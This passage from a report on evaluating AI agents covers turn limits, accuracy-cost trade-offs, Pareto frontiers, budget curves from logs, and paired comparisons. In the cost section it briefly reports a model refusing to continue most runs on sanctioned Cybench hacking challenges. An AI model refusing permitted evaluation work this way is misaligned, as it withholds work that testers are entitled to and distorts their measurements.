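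*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on that draft. The network's members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States and the United Kingdom. The network asks testers to record the model version, the provider, the exact version of the code and all relevant settings, and to report the reasoning effort and the statistical uncertainty with the results. Testers should also keep full logs of the model's work and the judge's decisions, and label each log as a trial, a development run or a final test.

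A turn limit would count as one of those settings, but the list omits truncation, forced answers and cost. The document leaves problems specific to testing agents to other guidance, including NIST's draft.

NIST's *New Report* introduces a second publication, AI 800-3, about statistical models for benchmark results. NIST warns that common methods can rest on unstated assumptions, confuse different meanings of performance or misjudge uncertainty. The accuracy figures in the invented record, 63.5% and 59.0%, illustrate the second problem because both are correct but measure different things.

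The most specific advice for agents is in *Best Practices for Evaluations*, a guide for contributors to Inspect Evals, a software project that maintains a shared collection of tests. It recommends that contributors record each run's length, duration, configuration version and reason for ending. It also recommends that they define what counts as a turn and have a capable model attempt the task to confirm that the limit is high enough. Of these records, the reason for ending is the most useful for checking a score, because nobody can calculate the truncation rate afterwards without it.

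## Comparing systems on accuracy and cost

Comparing two agents is easy when one is both more accurate and cheaper. Usually, though, the more accurate agent costs more, and which agent is more accurate can depend on the limit on tool use.

OpenRouter's BrowseComp runs of August 2026 show both problems, because they test the same models with several limits and search engines and give the average cost per question. The results need some caution because OpenRouter sells access to the models and earns more when customers use them more. It also ran different configurations on different numbers of questions, ranging from 99 to 1,241 among the ten highest scores.

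### A ranking that reverses

Three search engines have results for both Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Search engine | Model | 1 turn | 5 turns | 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Claude Opus 5 | 35.8% | 66.5% | 89.0% |
| Perplexity | GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.3% | 65.2% | 82.4% |
| Exa | Claude Opus 5 | 29.4% | 52.5% | 82.2% |
| Exa | GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.7% | 60.1% | 77.8% |
| Parallel | Claude Opus 5 | 30.8% | 57.8% | 86.3% |
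| Parallel | GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.7% | 60.2% | 77.9% |

With one turn, Sol leads on every engine, by 10.5 to 17.3 percentage points. With five turns, Opus 5 is slightly ahead on Perplexity and behind on the other two engines. With 25 turns, Opus 5 leads on all three, by 4.4 to 8.4 points.

The one-turn gap is hard to interpret because Opus 5 may have lost points by not finishing. Empty answers score zero, and OpenRouter does not publish how many runs ended without an answer. For unfinished runs to explain the whole 10.5-point gap with Perplexity, they would have to make up about 32% of Opus 5's runs, assuming that Sol always answered and that Opus 5 would have been right in a third of its unfinished runs if forced to answer.

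The models also did different amounts of work in one turn. With Perplexity, Opus 5 took an average of 48 seconds and cost 14 cents per question, while Sol took 2.1 minutes and cost 20 cents. Sol may have reasoned for longer or made more searches within its turn.

The reversal is weaker on a second benchmark. OpenRouter's *DeepSearchQA* (2026) gives results for questions whose answers are lists, and counts an answer as correct only if the list is complete, with no extra items. With one turn, Sol again leads on all three engines, by 6.2 to 8.4 points. With 25 turns, Opus 5 leads on all three, but only by 1.5 to 3.4 points. Even Opus 5's largest lead, with Parallel, has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.8 to 7.6 points, so it could be due to chance.

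A third benchmark shows no reversal. In OpenRouter's *WideSearch* (2026), the agent fills in a whole table, and the main score gives partial credit for correct items. Sol leads Opus 5 at every limit on all three engines, by 8.6 to 15.8 points. If only perfect tables count, the two models are nearly level. With Perplexity and 25 turns, Sol got 21.0% of its tables fully correct and Opus 5 got 20.2%.

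OpenRouter's *Live Web Search Benchmarks* concludes that the search budget matters more than any other factor. This holds on BrowseComp, where going from one turn to 25 added 31 to 56 points, but not on WideSearch. With Perplexity on WideSearch, the same change added 4.2 points for Sol, while replacing Opus 5 with Sol at 25 turns added 15.8.

### Cost per correct answer

Two simple measures combine accuracy and cost. If C is the average cost per question, including questions the agent got wrong, and A is accuracy, then

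cost per correct answer = C / A

cost per additional correct answer = (C₂ − C₁) / (A₂ − A₁).

The second formula compares a more expensive option with a cheaper one. In the next table, it compares each limit with the next lower limit for the same model. All runs used Perplexity. GPT-5.6 Luna is a cheaper model in the same family as Sol.

| Model | Turns | Cost per question | Cost per correct answer | Cost per additional correct answer |
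|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | $0.14 | $0.39 | |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5 | $0.51 | $0.77 | $1.21 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25 | $0.99 | $1.11 | $2.13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | $0.20 | $0.43 | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 | $0.29 | $0.44 | $0.48 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | $0.50 | $0.61 | $1.22 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1 | $0.017 | $0.05 | |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 5 | $0.037 | $0.06 | $0.09 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25 | $0.099 | $0.13 | $0.36 |

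Raising Opus 5's limit from five turns to 25 would cost $480 more per 1,000 questions and produce 225 more correct answers, or $2.13 per additional correct answer. The average of $1.11 per correct answer understates the cost of these extra answers because it spreads the cost of the hard questions over the easy ones.

Cost per correct answer also does not show how many questions the agent fails. For Opus 5, it is almost three times as high with 25 turns as with one, but with one turn the agent gets 64% of the questions wrong. A customer who needs answers to those questions cannot substitute cheaper answers to other ones.

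*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) reports an extreme case from tests of agents on 39 hacking challenges from the Cybench benchmark. In its main results, GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest cost per solved challenge, at 42 cents, but solved only 9.4% of the challenges. It refused to continue in 106 of its 117 runs, which made those runs very cheap.

The cost per additional correct answer depends on the starting point. For a customer who already uses Sol with 25 turns, switching to Opus 5 with 25 turns costs $7.42 per additional correct answer, because it adds 49 cents per question and raises accuracy by only 6.6 points. The measure is also unreliable when two accuracies are close. At five turns, Opus 5 leads Sol by 1.3 points, which gives a cost of about $17 per additional correct answer, but this figure is meaningless if the lead is due to chance.

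### Drawing the frontier by hand

The accuracy-cost frontier, also called the Pareto frontier, compares systems without combining accuracy and cost into one number. It leaves out a system only if another is at least as accurate, costs no more, and is better on at least one of the two. To find the frontier, a tester sorts the systems by cost and keeps each one that is more accurate than every cheaper system.

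The next table does this for six of OpenRouter's configurations, all of which use Perplexity. DeepSeek V4 Flash is a cheap model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

| Configuration | Cost per question | Accuracy | Best accuracy at lower cost | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, 5 turns | $0.037 | 57.0% | | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, 25 turns | $0.076 | 77.0% | 57.0% | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, 25 turns | $0.099 | 74.0% | 77.0% | No |
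| GPT-5.6 Sol, 25 turns | $0.50 | 82.4% | 77.0% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5, 5 turns | $0.51 | 66.5% | 82.4% | No |
| Claude Opus 5, 25 turns | $0.99 | 89.0% | 82.4% | Yes |

Opus 5 with five turns is not on the frontier because Sol with 25 turns costs a cent less and scores 15.9 points more. If the tester includes all 37 configurations, the four on the frontier stay there and four others join them. The added four all use the Parallel search engine and cost 6 cents or less per question.

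A frontier does not show how uncertain each system's position is. DeepSeek V4 Flash and Luna each answered only 100 questions with Perplexity at 25 turns. The three-point gap between them has a margin of error of about 12 points either way, so Luna may belong on the frontier. Even Sol may not be more accurate than DeepSeek V4 Flash, which costs less than a sixth as much.

Noise also makes a frontier look better than it is. Configurations that scored well by luck are more likely to end up on it, and testing more configurations produces more of them. One remedy is to choose the frontier using half of the questions and report accuracy on the other half.

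The systems on the frontier also depend on whether accuracy is plotted against cost or time. Opus 5 with Perplexity and one turn is on OpenRouter's frontier for accuracy and time because it is so fast, although cheaper systems are more accurate. *CUA-Speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) draws separate time and cost frontiers for agents that control a computer. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash both reached the top score of 91.6% in about the same time, but Astra cost 71 cents per task and Gemini 11 cents.

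### What accuracy-cost comparisons have found

*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and others, 2024) made an early call for reporting accuracy and cost together. According to *What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?* (Simhadri, 2026), the 2024 paper argued that many leading agents were needlessly complex and expensive, and drew accuracy-cost frontiers for several benchmarks.

Some of the same researchers then built HAL, the leaderboard whose $40,000 cost is discussed above. The models tested in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) are now old, but the results show that the most expensive run was rarely the most accurate. It was on the frontier in only one of nine benchmarks. On average, fewer than a third of the models were on the frontier. The very cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash was on it in seven benchmarks, and GPT-5 in four.

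Unlike the table above, HAL joins the systems on its frontier with straight lines and drops any system that falls below them, because a customer can mix two agents by choosing between them at random. By OpenRouter's figures, a customer could send 46% of questions to Opus 5 and the rest to DeepSeek V4 Flash, both with 25 turns, and get 82.5% accuracy for about 50 cents per question. Sol scores 82.4% for the same price, so it would fall just below a frontier drawn this way. HAL also includes a point at zero cost and zero accuracy to represent using no agent.

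Kapoor and colleagues drew a second set of frontiers using tokens instead of dollars. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the token frontier in three of eight benchmarks but on the dollar frontier in only one, because its tokens were expensive. A token frontier does not change when prices do, which matters because the price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% after its release. But it ignores differences in price per token, and an input token for Opus 4.1 cost 150 times as much as one for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

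The harness can affect cost more than accuracy. On Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, the whole test cost $171 using one harness with GPT-5 and $1,577 using another with Claude Sonnet 4, while accuracy differed by two points. The models also differed, so the harness explains only part of the ninefold difference in cost.

Simhadri kept the model fixed and compared several ways of spending more on each question, all built on the ReAct loop. The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Flash on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The last column compares each method with a single run.

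| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per question | Tokens per correct answer | Tokens per additional correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single run | 38.3% | 9,200 | 24,000 | |
| A single run, then one revision without new searches | 39.2% | 12,400 | 31,700 | 360,000 |
| Three runs and a vote | 44.4% | 27,800 | 63,100 | 310,000 |
| Three runs, combined by another model call | 42.8% | 35,400 | 83,500 | 580,000 |
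| Up to seven attempts, each with feedback on the last (Reflexion) | 46.0% | 46,600 | 101,300 | 490,000 |

A single run used an average of 24,000 tokens per correct answer. Each additional correct answer took about 13 times as many tokens, even with the most efficient of the other methods. Combining three runs with another model call is off the frontier of accuracy and token use, because voting used fewer tokens and was slightly more accurate. Both methods' scores varied by about four points between repetitions, so only the difference in token use is clear.

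Reflexion's place on the frontier is too favourable because the harness compared each attempt with the reference answer and stopped as soon as one was right. A real user has no reference answer, so the agent would sometimes continue past a correct answer or stop at a wrong one. Simhadri expects lower accuracy and higher cost in real use.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, one revision raised accuracy from 75.7% to 85.9% and used about 10,000 tokens per additional correct answer. Simhadri suggests that a model can often correct its arithmetic by rereading its work, but cannot find missing evidence that way. The accuracy gained from using more tokens therefore depends on the kind of mistake the agent makes.

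### Drawing a whole curve from one set of runs

One result per system gives only one point on the graph. The method for pilots also works for costs: a tester can get a whole curve by cutting the logs of long runs at a series of budgets. If run i cost cᵢ in full and there are N runs, then for a budget of B per question

accuracy A(B) = (correct runs with cᵢ ≤ B) / N

average cost C(B) = (1/N) × Σ min(cᵢ, B).

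The second formula is slightly too low, because a run usually goes a little over its budget before the harness stops it.

Suppose five runs cost $0.20, $0.40, $0.70, $1.10 and $2.00, and the first, second and fourth are correct.

| Budget per question | Accuracy | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 40% | $0.42 |
| $1.20 | 60% | $0.72 |
| $2.00 | 60% | $0.88 |

When comparing this agent with others, the tester should plot its average cost, not its budget. Otherwise the agent looks more expensive than systems plotted by average cost.

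As in a pilot, the agent must not know its budget. The log must also contain the agent's answer at each cut, so a curve can include forced answers only if the harness branched the run at each cut to ask for them.

Kassianik and colleagues used this method on completed runs, counting a run as failed once its cost passed 80 cents. Their agents had no information about the cost budget, but did have the limits on a few paid tools in the second of the two tests. The table gives results for the hacking challenges, with 95% confidence intervals for the gain.

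| Model | Accuracy when cut at $0.80 | Accuracy of the full runs | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 2.6 (0.0 to 6.0) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 10.3 (4.3 to 17.1) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 18.8 (10.3 to 29.1) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43.9% | 43.9% | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.0) |

The ranking stays the same, but the gap by which Opus 4.8 trails DeepSeek V4 Flash shrinks from about 20 points to 12. DeepSeek V4 Pro seems to gain nothing from a larger budget only because its runs were actually limited to 75 cents, so cutting them off at 80 cents had no effect. A curve computed from logs can't show how a system would perform with a limit higher than that of the original runs.

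The second test, BOTS v1, has 31 questions about records of a simulated attack on a company. Kassianik and colleagues ran DeepSeek V4 Flash on it with two real cost limits. It scored 73.0% with a limit of $2.10 and 73.9% with a limit of $4.20, and the confidence interval for the difference was −4.9 to 6.9 points. The harness also had a limit of 250 messages, which stopped 8 of 93 runs at the lower cost limit and 14 at the higher one. Some runs therefore could not use the larger budget, so the test may understate how much a larger budget improves the score.

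The ranking of systems can change with the cutoff, even within the same runs. *The Default Trap* (2026) tested an airline customer-service agent with no plan, with plan A and with plan B, and counted successes after different numbers of model replies. After ten replies, plan B led with 15.4% and the agent with no plan was last with 7.7%. After twenty, the agent with no plan led with 30.8% and plan A was last with 25.6%. By the end, plan B led again with 33.3%. The percentages fit a sample of 39 runs, so most of these gaps amount to one to three runs, and none of the three rankings is reliable.

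Simhadri's budget curves look similar but measure accuracy only among the cheapest finished runs that together fit within a total budget. In the five-run example, a budget of $0.60 covers the two cheapest runs and gives 100% accuracy, while $1.30 covers three runs and gives 67%. Accuracy falls as the budget grows because the expensive, difficult questions are included last. Nobody could run the questions in this order in practice, because they would need to know what each one will cost before answering it. The method does not affect the averages in the HotPotQA table.

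### When rankings settle

A tester can also use logs to find the limit above which the ranking stops changing. *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) did this for 12 systems that answered questions with up to 100 tool calls. It replaced the search engine with a language model that wrote a document for each query, to control how many documents looked trustworthy, were relevant and were factually correct.

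Rankings by the share of correct answers became reasonably stable only at a limit of about 50 tool calls. Lower limits put agents with high reasoning settings at a disadvantage because they search a lot. Rankings by the reliability-aware score (RAS) were already informative at a limit of about ten calls.

RAS gives credit for not answering when the evidence is bad. Let ρ be the share of trustworthy-looking documents, times the share of relevant ones, times the share of factually correct ones. A run then scores

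- 1 for a correct answer
- 1 − ρ if the agent says it does not know or runs out of tool calls
- 0 for a wrong answer or one without the required answer tag.

If half of the documents are irrelevant and the documents have no other faults, ρ is 0.5 and a run that hits the limit scores 0.5. If all are irrelevant, the run scores 1, the same as a correct answer.

This definition explains much of the stability. When the evidence is bad, running out of calls lowers an agent's score little or not at all, so changing the limit has little effect. Under the worst conditions, GPT-5-mini with high reasoning got only 27% of questions right but had a RAS of 0.96. Rousseau and colleagues acknowledge that reaching the limit and admitting ignorance are different behaviours, and also report them separately. Their result therefore supports a ten-call limit for ranking agents by RAS, but not for determining which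 agent finds the most answers.

### What counts as a fair comparison

OpenRouter's results with Perplexity give a different winner, or a very different gap, depending on what the tester makes equal.

| What is equal | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| One turn | 35.8% | 46.3% |
| 25 turns | 89.0% | 82.4% |
| About 50 cents per question | 66.5% | 82.4% |

Testers can give each model the same number of calls or turns to measure how well it uses each opportunity to search. This comparison doesn't account for how much a model thinks between searches or what that thinking costs. At 25 turns, Opus 5 costs about twice as much per question as Sol.

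Comparing agents at equal token counts takes their reasoning into account but can favor an agent that works badly. In tests by Aggarwal and colleagues, an agent using Gemini 3 Flash Preview with low reasoning generated an average of 1,598 tokens and made 56 model calls per task. With medium reasoning, it generated 4,125 tokens but made only 32.5 calls, because it repeated fewer failed actions. Medium reasoning was also faster and raised the score from 33.6% to 57.6%. Going by these averages, a limit of 2,000 generated tokens would stop the agent with medium reasoning but not the one with low reasoning, and a limit of 40 calls would do the opposite.

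Comparing systems at equal spending is the natural standard for a buyer. It counts model prices and search fees in one unit, and it lets a cheaper model use its price advantage to search for longer. However, the result can change as soon as a company changes its prices, and it also depends on the search engine. Opus 5 with 25 turns cost $0.99 per question with Perplexity and $1.68 with Parallel.

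The fourth standard lets each developer choose its own harness and settings. HAL's results are a good argument for this, because Claude models did better with one web-browsing harness and OpenAI's models with another. Using a single harness for every model would have favoured one of the companies.

The objection to preferred settings is that nobody can tell how much of a score comes from the model. *OfficePrism* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2027) tested ten models in five harnesses on 420 office tasks. With the same model and the same way of presenting the tools, the gap between the best and worst harness was typically 8.6 points and reached 15.4. Two models could easily differ by less than that. Preferred settings therefore suit a comparison of finished products, but comparing models requires at least one harness that they all share.

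A tester who can afford it should publish a curve of accuracy against cost for each system, with turns, tokens and dollars recorded at each point. Readers can then apply the standard that fits their purpose. If the curves cross, the tester should say where, because no single ranking is right for every budget.

### Paired comparisons

Systems being compared should answer the same questions, because otherwise one may get an easier set. This is a risk in OpenRouter's results, where Opus 5 answered 573 questions with Perplexity at 25 turns and Sol answered 632. The systems should also have the same search results available, which is why Chen and colleagues replaced the live web with a fixed collection of documents.

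Using the same questions also makes the comparison more precise, because only the questions on which the systems disagree affect the difference. If A alone is right on b of n questions and B alone is right on c, then

difference = (b − c) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

Suppose system A gets 130 of 200 questions right and system B gets 118. Both are right on 110, A alone on 20 and B alone on 8. The difference is 6.0 points with a standard error of 2.6, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 11.1 points. If the tester treated the results as two separate samples, the interval would run from −3.5 to 15.5 points, which includes zero, so the same data would not show that A is better.

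Pairing results by model can change the direction of a comparison. *OfficePrism* compared showing agents every tool description at once with letting them search for tools. In the ReAct harness, tool search lowered the score for eight of the ten models tested both ways, and the median change was −1.4 points. The overall median was higher with tool search (71.2%) than with all descriptions (69.8%), but the tool search figure covers 14 models and the other covers only ten.

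For measures such as cost per correct answer, a tester can calculate a 95% interval for the difference between two systems by bootstrapping. The tester draws as many questions as the test contains, at random and with repeats allowed, and calculates the difference on that sample. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. Each time a question is drawn, the sample must include both systems' results and costs for it. If the test ran each question three times, the sample should include all three runs, because they are not three independent questions.

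A bootstrap only resamples the results observed in a test. When Kassianik and colleagues cut off DeepSeek V4 Flash's BOTS v1 runs at 80 cents, the score did not change, and the bootstrap interval for the gain from a larger budget was 0.0 to 0.0. The larger budget could still help on questions outside the sample. If it helped on one question in 20, a sample of 31 questions would include none of those questions about a fifth of the time.

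Testers who cannot afford to run a full benchmark can choose a smaller set of tasks that keeps the ranking of earlier agents. Aggarwal and colleagues cut OSWorld from 295 tasks to 50 in this way. They checked the method on agents whose results were not used to select the tasks, and required a correlation of at least 0.95 between the rankings on the small and full sets. A set this small can separate strong agents from weak ones, but not two agents a few points apart, because a score of 90% on 50 tasks has a standard error of about four points.
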